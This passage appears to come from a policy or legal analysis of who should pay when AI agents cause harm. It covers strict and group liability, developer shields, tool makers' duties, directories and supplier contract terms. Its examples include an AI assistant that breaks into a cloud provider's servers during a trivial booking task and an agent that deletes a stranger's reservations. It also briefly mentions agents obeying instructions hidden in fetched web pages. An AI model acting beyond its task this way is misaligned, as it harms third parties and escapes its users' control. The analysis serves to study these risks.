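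Britain already has such a rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to show that the software was faulty. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The European think tank interface cites a later British statute, the Automated Vehicles Act, as a parallel for agents because it shifts liability from the occupant to manufacturers or software developers. The 2018 rule is the better parallel for compensation because the software firm pays only if the insurer recovers from it.

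Nuclear law concentrates liability even more. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without fault, and victims cannot sue its suppliers. Lawyers call this *channelling*. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, and national law may cap what it owes. It can recover money only from a supplier whose written contract allows it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. Channelling reassured suppliers that one accident would not ruin them, and it let insurers commit all their money to one policyholder. But a careless supplier can pay nothing. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the plant's operator, TEPCO, owed so much compensation that it needed government support, while Japan's channelling law shielded the companies that had built the reactors.

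In both industries, it was clear who would pay before any accident. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator at a fixed address. A car has a number plate and, in almost every case, a compulsory insurance policy. An agent needs neither a licence nor a policy, and most of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. Several agents may also contribute to one loss, and their makers may be in different countries.

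IMDA mentions ability to pay and closeness to the harm as two grounds for choosing the first payer. These often point to different firms. The ten-person travel agency was closest to the guesthouse, but the model developer had far more money.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, proposes the simpler rule that whoever runs the model is liable. Google would be responsible for what the Chinese model Kimi does on Google's hardware, and a private individual would be responsible for what a DeepSeek model does on their home computer or in a cloud they rent. This works well for downloaded models, whose developers may be beyond a victim's reach. But where a model runs has little to do with who could have prevented the harm. If the model is hosted, the developer would usually pay, while a small shop that downloaded a similar model would have to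 pay for the same mistake itself.

A legislature could combine IMDA's two grounds. The victim would claim first from the firm named on the booking, and the model developer would have to pay if that firm did not pay within, say, ninety days. This would work only if the victim could trace the agent to both firms, which is one reason Srinivasan would give every agent an identity linked to its developer.

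The firms would still have to divide the loss among themselves, which is harder when nobody was careless because courts usually decide contribution by comparing the parties' blame. IMDA suggests that each firm's level of control could also be relevant. In the guesthouse example, the agency might pay the $3,000 first. If the loss were then split equally, the agency, the firm that built its agent and the booking agent's owner would each bear $1,000. If it were split by control, the agency might bear $300 and the other two $1,350 each, because one wrote the retry rule and the other created the free holds. A court could justify either split without finding that any component had malfunctioned.

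The big advantage of group liability for composition failures is that the guesthouse gets paid even if all the software worked as it should. A party is liable if it belongs to a defined group and helped cause the harm. By contrast, product liability still requires a defective product, and a rule about unintended actions requires an action that went wrong.

### Objections to strict liability

IMDA's group worried that strict liability would expose firms to unlimited claims. Blasting and defective toasters cause fairly predictable kinds of harm, whereas harm from a general-purpose agent may spread widely and unpredictably. Firms might keep useful agents off the market because nobody could estimate how much they might owe.

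Supporters can reply that the losses exist whatever the rule, and that if Y cannot estimate the harm its assistant might do, Z is even less able to. This reply is less persuasive when an agent greatly benefits people who never pay for it. Herbosch accepts that society should sometimes bear part of the risk to encourage innovation. A public compensation fund could do this without leaving the loss with the stranger the agent harmed.

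Some members also feared that users would become careless if somebody else always paid. This is more likely for losses that users suffer themselves than for losses they cause to strangers, since victims rarely sue somebody like Alice anyway. A strict rule can still reduce compensation for a careless victim, as the EU directive allows. It can also let the firm that paid recover the money from a user who ignored a clear warning. Z would get its full $100,000, and Y could seek repayment from Alice if she had switched off a safeguard she understood.

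A third complaint in IMDA's paper is that strict liability treats firms that invest in testing the same as firms that don't. Some members answered that even a careful firm releases its agent knowing it is unpredictable. A stronger answer is that the careful firm will usually pay less in total. If thorough testing reduces a firm's break-ins from five a year to one, at $100,000 each, its yearly bill falls from $500,000 to $100,000. The complaint has some force against group liability, because if a court divided every loss by control alone, a careful system provider would pay the same share as a careless one. Courts should therefore compare the firms' care when one was plainly less careful than the others, and divide the loss by control only when care doesn't distinguish them.

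Small developers might suffer most. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports the argument of Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, that liability rules that vary by state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A large developer can survive a $5 million claim that would bankrupt a start-up. But excusing the start-up would make strangers subsidise it by bearing the losses it causes. The EU directive has a better solution for software components, which is to let a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software agree in its contract not to recover from that firm. The victim still collects in full from the manufacturer. This protection is limited, because the victim can also sue the small firm directly if its component was defective.

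Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models, but the threat of lawsuits may discourage them from looking for those risks or telling anyone about them. He concludes that liability after the fact is not enough by itself and that government or neutral experts should check developers' work in advance.

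Negligence gives developers more reason than strict liability does to avoid investigating their models. A developer's internal report that its model sometimes breaks into servers is strong evidence that the developer was careless to release it. Under strict liability the developer pays whether or not it knew, so it loses less by investigating, and the investigation may prevent some accidents. The report could still help a victim prove that the model was defective or caused the loss, so developers would have some reason not to publish it. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument for outside checks.

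### Caps, high-risk uses and other limits

IMDA's group discussed a compromise that would apply strict liability only to some agents or only to some losses. These two limits would affect the victims in the running examples very differently.

| Limit | Z's $100,000 | Strangers' losses to identity thieves | Guesthouse's $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses only | Not covered, since booking a class is a low-risk use | Not covered | Not covered |
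| A cap of $40,000 per incident | Partly covered | Compete with Z for the same $40,000 | Fully covered |
| Only harm one step away from the agent | Covered, since the agent broke into Z's servers | Doubtful, since the thieves came in between | Covered against the booking agent's owner, but perhaps not the agency |
| Consumer services only | Covered, since Alice is a consumer | Covered | Not covered, since the agency is a business |

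The first limit, based on intended use, is the most popular kind in AI regulation but the least suitable for general-purpose agents. Alice's assistant committed a serious computer crime during a trivial task, and its intended use gave no hint of the danger. A limit based on what the agent can do, such as browse freely or spend money, would match the risk better.

Caps make a firm's exposure easier to predict, but they leave victims without full compensation in the worst accidents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, takes the opposite approach in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It proposes strict liability for frontier developers only when they cause catastrophic harm, since such losses could be too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. Neither Z nor the guesthouse would benefit from this rule. A cap protects firms from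 ruin, while the institute's proposal is meant to make them take extreme risks seriously.

IMDA's group also considered shifting the burden of proof. If a court presumed that Y had been careless unless Y showed otherwise, Z would not need to inspect Y's tests. But a careful Y could rebut the presumption, so the shift would not help when everyone took reasonable care.

### A shield for certified developers

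Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in exchange for outside supervision. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models, but would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

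In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, Ball concedes that people who hope lawsuits will start a "race to the top" on safety have a point. But he thinks private bodies could keep up with the technology better than a central government regulator, especially if several of them competed. Because developers would choose who certifies them, these bodies might compete by being lenient. Ball acknowledges this risk, and his proposal includes safeguards against it.

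The shield seems limited to misuse by customers. If a criminal uses a certified model to break into Z's servers, Z cannot recover from the developer in tort and must pursue the criminal, who may be impossible to find or have no money. If the model breaks in on its own while carrying out a lawful task, no customer has misused it and the shield should not apply. A legislature could therefore adopt Ball's proposal and still make developers strictly liable for their models' unintended actions.

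SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would limit AI developers' liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and that it had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore still be protected. The bill would weaken negligence liability for the same disasters that the Future of Life Institute wants strict liability to cover.

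Ball's version would depend on the line between misuse and the model's own misbehaviour. If Alice had typed "get me into that class, whatever it takes", a certified developer could argue that she had invited the break-in. Z's claim against the developer might then depend on how a court interpreted a message that Z had never seen.

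## Whether tool makers and platforms should answer for how agents use them

The firm that made the browser tool in Alice's assistant never saw her message either. Its tool received instructions to click on certain points of a screen and carried them out. On one view, the firm should not be liable as long as its tool works, because a tool with thousands of uses is neutral and its maker cannot answer for all of them. The opposing view treats the firm as a gatekeeper, because a model only produces text. Every harmful act therefore requires a tool, and the tool's maker may be able to block the worst acts at low cost.

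American courts have developed both views in cases about ship turbines, social media and laptop batteries. None of those cases involved a tool controlled by an AI agent, so lawyers have to argue by analogy.

### Sound parts and unsafe products

The component rule, with its exception for firms that take a substantial part in the integration, protects tool providers as well as making it hard for Z to sue the model developer. The Restatement calls any wider liability "unjust and inefficient", in a comment that Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). It would be unjust because the part's maker had no say in the finished product's design, and inefficient because the maker would have to study every customer's product, which the firm assembling it has to do anyway.

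A federal judge in Florida has applied the exception to an AI supplier. A mother sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI app over her teenage son's suicide, and the judge let her proceed against Google as a component maker. She had alleged that Google built the underlying model and "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. The judge also cited Google's cloud infrastructure as part of a "considerable level of involvement", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

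A firm that publishes a browser tool for anyone to download is far from that. It would be much closer if its engineers had worked with Y to decide which clicks needed Alice's approval.

However, the rule protects only parts that are not themselves defective. Railway's interface executed a valid request when it deleted PocketOS's data, but a token meant for changing web addresses could also wipe the live system. That looks like a flaw in the token itself, regardless of what a customer builds with it.

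### Whether executing a command counts as helping

A tool provider might also be liable for helping somebody else do wrong. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding the attack, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The justices unanimously rejected the claim.

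Aiding and abetting requires that the person helped committed a wrong, that the helper was generally aware of its role in something unlawful, and that the helper knowingly gave substantial assistance. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a helper who gave little assistance is liable only if it knew a lot. The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and their algorithms matched all kinds of content to whoever was likely to view it. The Court compared the platforms to email and mobile phones, and described leaving ISIS on them as "passive nonfeasance", meaning a mere failure to act.

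The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider, had received 163,148 notices of piracy by its subscribers in about two years, and a jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court reversed, holding that a service provider that knows some customers will infringe copyright is liable only if it encouraged them or tailored its service to infringement. Mann writes in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement* that lawyers might cite the case in disputes about "errant AI actors".

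These decisions would protect the maker of Alice's browser tool, partly because the tool is neutral and partly because neither the assistant nor Alice committed a wrong that the maker could have aided. The assistant is not a legal person, and Alice did nothing unlawful. Z would do better to allege that the tool provider was itself negligent, since negligence does not require the provider to have known what was happening. The provider could reply that the family in *Taamneh* had identified no duty on communication services to cut off customers who use them for illegal ends. But a tool that clicks the button or moves the money is more active than a website that leaves a video online.

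### Carrying words and moving money

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, the best-known legal protection for internet companies, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but not the forum. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, explains the background by distinguishing carriers, such as telephone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, from publishers, such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. He writes that internet companies have long claimed to be whichever suited them, and that Section 230 made this possible.

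In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the companion case to *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court avoided the question of how far the protection extends, as Howe reported in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*.

Section 230 seems unlikely to protect a payment service that carries out an agent's harmful order. The service could argue that it merely processed information from somebody else, but the victim is complaining about the transfer of money. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product rather than as a publisher.

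The protection fits a search tool better. If the tool fetches a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction, and an agent obeys it, the victim is complaining about the attacker's words. The tool's provider could plausibly claim that it only carried them.

### When a tool writes its own answer

Many search tools now summarise what they find. In January 2026, Google searches for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "yes". It then described subscription traps, changing company names and invoices based on telephone calls that had never happened. None of the pages the overview linked to connected the publisher with the dubious firms it named, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

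On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), held that the summaries were Google's own statements. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it should have to act only after learning of an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court had set that rule for ordinary search results in 2018. The Munich judges refused to extend it, for these reasons:

- The AI composed its own text, and some of its claims appeared in no source.
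- Google alone controlled the AI, and it could compare a summary with the sources without contacting the websites' owners.
- People need search results to use the internet, but they can manage without summaries.
- The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the false claims.

Google also argued that readers could check the summaries by following the links. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it, and that summaries would be far less useful if readers had to verify every one. It did not decide whether Google had to check a summary before anyone complained. The publisher had complained on 2 February, and Google still had not checked the text against its sources.

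Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. How far the theory extends is uncertain. The court issued an interim injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and awarded no damages. Such an injunction does not require fault, whereas a German claim for damages ordinarily does. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

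The Munich reasoning could still help to sort agents' tools. A tool that returns ten links leaves the judgment to the agent. If a tool instead wrongly answers "yes, this publisher is a scam" and the agent cancels an order, the tool has contributed a false statement that only its provider was in a position to check. A payment tool that executes an order exactly as written makes no such statement, so the reasoning would not apply to it.

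### The duty to warn about somebody else's part

In *DeVries*, the case in which Gorsuch dissented, the Supreme Court ruled against manufacturers whose own parts were sound. Five manufacturers had sold pumps, turbines and other equipment to the US Navy, often without the asbestos insulation it needed to work, which the Navy added later. Two veterans developed cancer and sued, and both died during the litigation. The asbestos makers had gone bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune, so the equipment makers were almost the only defendants left.

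By six votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn users when three conditions are met:

1. Its product requires the dangerous part.
2. It knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
3. It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

The first condition covers a product that would be useless without the part. The Court rejected a rule that would impose a duty to warn whenever a dangerous combination was foreseeable, because manufacturers would have to imagine every possible use and users would get too many warnings.

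The majority and Gorsuch's dissent both cited Calabresi's work on accident costs. The majority thought the equipment maker was often better placed to warn, since it knew what the finished combination would be. Gorsuch thought the asbestos maker was the least-cost avoider and that sharing the duty would weaken its incentive to warn. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat.

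The rule binds courts only in maritime cases. Elsewhere, a supplier generally has to warn only about its own product, as Faegre Drinker explains in *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*. If courts applied the rule to AI tools, it would not cover an ordinary browser tool, because people can use the tool without an agent. A tool that only agents can use would meet the first condition, but the claim would usually fail on the third condition because nearly all businesses in late 2026 know that AI models make mistakes.

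A warning would also do less good here than it could have on the ships. Sailors who knew about the asbestos could have worn masks, but a warning about Alice's assistant would have gone to Y or Alice, and Z could not have acted on it.

### A misread invoice

Suppose the ten-person travel agency gives its agent a payment tool. A tour operator sends an invoice for $480.00, and the agent misses the decimal point and orders a transfer of $48,000. The order is correctly formatted, the agent is authorised, and the account, which holds customers' deposits, has enough money, so the tool makes the transfer. The tour operator goes bankrupt the next day, and the $47,520 overpayment is lost.

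When the order arrives, the tool maker knows:

- that the agent's credentials are valid and belong to the agency;
- the amount, the time and the receiving account;
- the agency's earlier payments, including eleven to this operator, none above $900;
- that an agent sent the order, if the maker issues separate credentials to agents.

The tool provider has not seen the invoice or the agent's instructions, and it cannot tell whether a person approved the amount. Its only sign that something may be wrong is that the payment is more than fifty times larger than any earlier one.

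Whether the maker should have acted on that clue depends on the cost. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works. In this example, the tool handles a million agent payments a year, and 20 of them result from misreadings that lose $40,000 each, or $800,000 in total.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Misreadings stopped | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: hold any payment over ten times the payee's previous highest until a person confirms it | $60,000 | 15 | $600,000 |
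| Delay: wait a day before every payment, so that customers can cancel | $500,000 | 10 | $400,000 |
| Confirmation: require a person to approve every payment | $500,000 | 18 | $720,000 |

The limit costs $50,000 to run, plus $5 of staff time for each of the 2,000 payments it holds. Under the Learned Hand test, a tool maker without the limit would look careless. The delay costs more than it saves because it only works if somebody notices the mistake in time.

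Requiring a person to confirm every order prevents more in losses than it costs, but a maker that already has the limit would spend another $440,000 to prevent another $120,000 of losses. Confirming every order would also remove much of the reason for using an agent, and people who approve hundreds of orders a day tend to stop reading them.

So the gatekeeper argument works for mistakes that look unusual to the gatekeeper. If the agent had read $480 as $840, the payment would have looked normal, and the tool maker could have caught the error only by reading the invoice.

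American law on bank transfers already deals with a similar mistake. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a business that orders its bank to send too much normally bears the loss. The loss shifts to the bank if the two had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the business followed it, the bank did not, and the procedure would have caught the mistake. This rule encourages banks to follow the procedures they offer, but it gives them little reason to offer any. Competition may give them a reason. Visa and OpenAI are building agents that make purchases, and Schneier asks why anyone would trust such a system if Visa won't take responsibility for purchases its customers don't want.

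### If the maker advertises the tool for agents

Most people who see $48,000 on a payment page where they expected $480 will stop, so a page designed for people has a safeguard that its maker didn't have to build. A maker that sells its tool for use by agents knows that this safeguard is missing. That strengthens the case for an automatic limit and makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a misreading. Firms can overlook this difference between human and agent users. Railway's undo period, for example, at first protected only people using its website.

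In discussing Z, IMDA's group said that what a firm should do to guard against agents on its systems may depend on whether it knew of, intended or wanted their use. The group thought this could change as agents become common. The same distinction seems fair for tool makers. A payment service whose customers connect agents to a page built for people, without telling the service, has had less chance to adapt than one that markets itself to people who use agents.

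But advertising would not make the tool maker an accomplice. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1911 case in which a film company was liable because it had "invoked by advertisement" the infringing use of its films. Paying invoices with an agent is lawful, so advertising a tool for that purpose does not encourage wrongdoing. The advertising raises the standard of care but does not show intent to cause harm. The maker's terms of service may still leave the agency to bear the loss, depending on their wording and whether a court will enforce them.

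### Directories of agent tools

Agents and their builders often find tools in directories. Some directories, such as the official registry for the Model Context Protocol, do little more than describe tools and link to code stored elsewhere. A directory could also store, rank and review the tools, and take a share of the price.

The nearest precedents are lawsuits over goods that other firms sell on Amazon, and American courts disagree about whether Amazon is liable. Angela Bolger suffered severe burns when a replacement laptop battery she had bought on the site exploded. Amazon had stored the battery for the seller, charged her for it and shipped it in Amazon packaging. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, as a shop would be, because it had placed itself between buyer and seller and could press sellers to make safer goods. Section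 230 did not protect Amazon, because her claim rested on its part in the sale rather than the listing's content.

The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the court held that Amazon was not the seller because it had never owned the product.

A software directory would rarely be liable under the Texas test, because it seldom owns the tools it lists. Under California's reasoning, liability would depend on how much the directory does. A directory that stores a payment tool, recommends it and collects the fee, much as Amazon does with products, would be more likely to be liable than a page of links. California's approach suits agent tools better, because a directory that can remove a tool for every customer at once has real control over safety, whether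 or not it owns the code. The drawback of this approach is that a directory could reduce its risk of liability by reviewing tools less.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is narrower. Its platform clause covers online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, and only if a product's presentation would lead an average consumer to think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied it. A victim who cannot identify a responsible firm in the EU can ask the platform to name one or the platform's own supplier. The platform becomes liable if it names neither within a month.

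A marketplace can therefore avoid liability by keeping good records of its sellers, which costs little and gives victims somebody to sue. But the clause gives the marketplace no reason to check whether a tool is safe, and would not cover a directory that serves only businesses.

A directory can scan a tool's code for stolen passwords or hidden commands, but the *CoSA* study found that skills that each pass a security scan can still do harm when an agent combines them. A directory that must pay for harm caused by malicious tools will look for them, but making it pay for every harmful combination would require it to predict what its customers will build.

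### Parts that an agent picks for itself

The component rule can excuse the maker of a non-defective part from liability because someone else chose the parts and sold the finished product. For example, a car company selects the tyres for its racing car, so an injured driver can sue the car company. Srinivasan points out that the rule assumes fixed, predetermined components. When one agent calls another during a job, a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a product from parts it had never specified.

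If no one counts as the assembler, a rule that excuses suppliers of sound parts could excuse everyone, because each supplier would say that its part was sound. Treating the first agent's developer as the assembler avoids that result, and it is fair to the extent that the developer wrote the rules by which its agent chooses tools. If the deployer supplied its own list of approved tools, the deployer looks more like the assembler.

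Tool makers also have more influence than tyre makers over whether their product is chosen. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool comes with a written description that the model can read when selecting which tool to call. A maker that describes its tool as suitable for every payment encourages agents to use it even for payments it handles badly. The component rule could reasonably protect a tool maker only if its description is accurate and discloses any side effects.

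This would cost very little, and it might have prevented the guesthouse's $3,000 loss. If the booking agent's description had said that it holds rooms for one hour, the firm that wrote the hourly retry rule could have told its agent to release the rooms before searching again.

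## The case for dividing the risk by contract

An accurate tool description tells customers about a risk, and a contract can state who will pay if the harm occurs. The booking agent's owner could promise every firm that calls the agent that it will release unused holds within a minute and cover any loss if it doesn't. It might charge a little more for that promise. Supporters of contract think firms in a chain can divide most losses better than a court could, because the firms know their own costs and can agree on a price before anything goes wrong.

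### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic version of this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops, and a fence would cost less than the lost crops. If the rancher must pay for the damage, he will build the fence. If he doesn't have to, the farmer will offer him money to build it. As long as the two can bargain freely, the fence gets built either way, and the law only decides who pays for it.

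Suppose misread invoices cost the ten-person travel agency $30,000 a year. The firm that built its AI agent could prevent them with an automatic check costing $8,000 a year, while the agency could prevent them only by hiring a part-time clerk for $20,000. If the law leaves the loss with the agency, the agency can offer the builder $12,000 for the check, and both are better off. If the law puts the loss on the builder, the builder will install the check to avoid it.

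A court would have to work out these costs after the accident, from evidence that each side had reason to slant. A contract can also assign the loss to a firm that could not have prevented it but can bear it more easily, perhaps because it has insurance. And it can include remedies that a court would be unlikely to create. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent buys goods continuously while a person reviews the orders only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days.

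Some evidence suggests that such bargains happen. In 2023 many businesses feared that text or images from an AI model might infringe copyright. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI responded by promising to cover certain copyright claims against their paying customers, although no court or statute required it. The developers had chosen the training data, so they were in a good position to judge the risk.

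Coase knew that real bargaining is rarely free, and much of his article is about what happens when it isn't. For contracts to divide agent losses well, several things have to be true:

- The firms can estimate the risk well enough to put a price on it.
- Negotiating costs less than the loss at stake.
- Whoever accepts the loss has the money to pay it.
- Everyone who might suffer the loss takes part in the bargain.

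Z, the cloud provider in Alice's case, does not meet the last condition. Suppose Y and its model developer could prevent break-ins for $20,000 a year, and the break-ins cost outsiders $100,000 a year. If neither firm owes outsiders anything, the two profit most by agreeing to spend nothing. If tort law makes either firm pay for the harm, they have a reason to agree on which of them will spend the $20,000. So a contract can divide a loss among the firms in a chain only if another rule makes at least one of them liable for it.

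Outsiders can sometimes become party to a contract. The guesthouse could state on its website that nobody may hold more than two rooms at once. But FKKS point out that when an agent rather than a person encounters such terms, it is an open question whether the person behind it had notice of them and agreed. The guesthouse would also have to foresee the trouble.

### What the suppliers' terms say

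OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish standard terms for business customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products to a general services agreement. The table uses the May 2025 version of that agreement, in which OpenAI limits the damages it must pay to a year's fees. The version dated 1 January 2026 has the same limit, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the agreement.

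Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Google Cloud's *Service terms* cover both Google's models and its platform for building agents. Google Cloud's summary of changes (2026) dates the first clauses on agents to 8 April 2025 and lists revisions up to July 2026. Google's main cloud terms, which contain the general limit on damages, date from 12 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

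| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud, including its agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Agreement of May 2025, new version January 2026; service terms of November 2026 | June 2025 | Service terms of mid-2026; main terms of October 2026 |
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | No promise about performance; "as is" | None, as far as the law allows |
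| Cap on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| What the supplier's indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims, including those over training data |
| Main exclusions from it | Combination with other firms' products; output the customer should have known was infringing | Combination with other firms' technology; the customer's own changes and data | Modified output; bypassed filters; other firms' models |
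| What the customer's indemnity covers | Claims related to its applications, its content or its breach of the agreement | Claims related to its inputs or to forbidden uses | Claims over its data, its applications and forbidden uses, including those by AI agents |
| Who answers for the agent's actions | The customer | The customer, for all activity under its account | The customer, who is "solely responsible" |
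| Outside tools | At the customer's own risk | Not Anthropic's responsibility | Google disclaims all liability |

The developers have accepted the risk of copyright claims but not the risk of what an agent does. Even the copyright promise is weaker for agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude claims that arise from combining their services with someone else's technology, and an agent that uses outside tools is such a combination.

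Suppliers often release agent features first as previews, which come with even less contractual protection. Anthropic's undated *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for a preview to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Google's limit for previews is $25,000 or its ordinary cap, whichever is lower. OpenAI's 2025 agreement excludes all liability for previews.

Tool providers' terms follow a similar pattern. Linear makes software for tracking programming work, which coding agents can read and update. In its *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026), Linear promises to defend customers against intellectual property claims over its service, while customers are responsible for claims arising from what they submit. The caps on damages used to protect only Linear, but since 11 July they have protected customers too.

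Vercel, a web-hosting company with a marketplace for add-on tools, treats a customer's outside tools as the customer's authorised users. Their actions bind the customer, according to an undated copy of the company's notice, Host Hunters' *Updates to legal terms*. So if an agent uses a customer's account to change a live website, the change counts as the customer's own.

OpenAI also runs a directory of apps that ChatGPT can call. Under the November terms, OpenAI may review or remove an app but does not have to. In the same terms, it tells customers in capital letters to add only apps they know and trust. A business that chooses its own apps can reasonably accept that responsibility, but it has little ability to examine an app's code.

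### Following a million dollars through the contracts

Suppose a tour company builds an agent on a hosted model and connects it to an outside tool for updating bookings. While correcting a timetable, the agent deletes the reservations of a ferry operator that has no contract with anyone in the chain. The ferry operator loses $1,000,000, and a court orders the tour company to pay. In the previous twelve months, the tour company paid the tool provider $6,000 and the model developer $40,000, and both suppliers' contracts cap damages at a year's fees.

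The tour company turns to the tool provider first. The tool did what its documentation said it would, so the provider has probably broken no promise and owes nothing. If it did break a promise, it owes at most $6,000.

The developer owes at most $40,000, and the tour company may struggle to get even that. Under OpenAI's agreement, the tour company would have to show that the service did not match its documentation, which is difficult if the documentation warns that models make mistakes. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude indirect losses, and either would argue that these include money paid to a stranger. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's cap has no such exception, though it applies only as far as the law permits.

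The tour company might instead claim contribution in tort, arguing that the developer was careless too. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, so it could limit that claim as well. The English contribution statute leaves contracts of this kind in force. A court could therefore hold the developer responsible for 40 percent of the loss, or $400,000, and the tour company would still collect no more than $40,000.

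The ferry operator never agreed to any cap, so it can sue the developer for the full amount. If it wins, the developer can claim under the customer's indemnity. OpenAI requires customers to cover third-party claims related to their applications, plus legal fees, with no upper limit. The tour company would then have to pay the million dollars after all. The company could still contest the indemnity, since many American courts will not make one firm pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it.

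Anthropic's indemnity looks narrower because it does not cover every claim about a customer's application, but it does cover claims related to the customer's "inputs", meaning whatever the customer or its users submit to the service. A program like Codex submits every tool result along with the user's request, so on a broad reading almost anything an agent does is related to an input. A court might prefer a narrower reading, such as one limited to claims that the customer had no right to use the data it submitted.

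The table shows where the loss could end up. The last row assumes that the tour company recovers nothing from its suppliers.

| What happens | Tool provider | Developer | Tour company | Ferry operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry operator sues the tour company, which can pay | $0 to $6,000 | $0 to $40,000 | $954,000 to $1,000,000 | $0 |
| It sues the developer, and the indemnity holds | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
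| The same, but the tour company has only $300,000 | $0 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Only the tour company is liable, and it has only $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | $700,000 |

The contract assigns nearly all the loss to the deployer, but the deployer can pay only what it can afford, and the developer or the victim bears the rest. A developer that sells mainly to small firms therefore has less protection than its indemnity provides on paper.

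Enforcing these terms is also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both require arbitration, a private alternative to court. A deployer with several suppliers may have to argue over the same accident several times, before different arbitrators who could reach different conclusions, and few firms would do that for $46,000.

### How card payments divide losses

Card payments show that firms can share losses by contract without negotiating with one another. A purchase involves the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the shop and the shop's bank. The shop has no contract with the issuing bank. But both banks agree to follow the rules of a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and each passes the relevant rules on to its own customer. A disputed payment then goes through a procedure known as a *chargeback*:

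1. The cardholder complains to the issuing bank.
2. If the complaint fits one of the network's categories, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, the issuing bank takes the money back from the shop's bank.
3. The shop's bank takes it from the shop.
4. The shop can send evidence that the sale was proper. If the banks still disagree, the network decides.

The networks also use *liability shifts*, which move a loss to whichever party did not use a particular safeguard. Since October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit chip card used in an American shop has generally fallen on the shop's side if the shop had no chip reader. Online, a shop can usually pass fraud losses to the issuing bank if it has that bank verify the buyer through 3-D Secure. These rules depend on facts that anyone can check, so nobody has to decide how careful the shop was in general.

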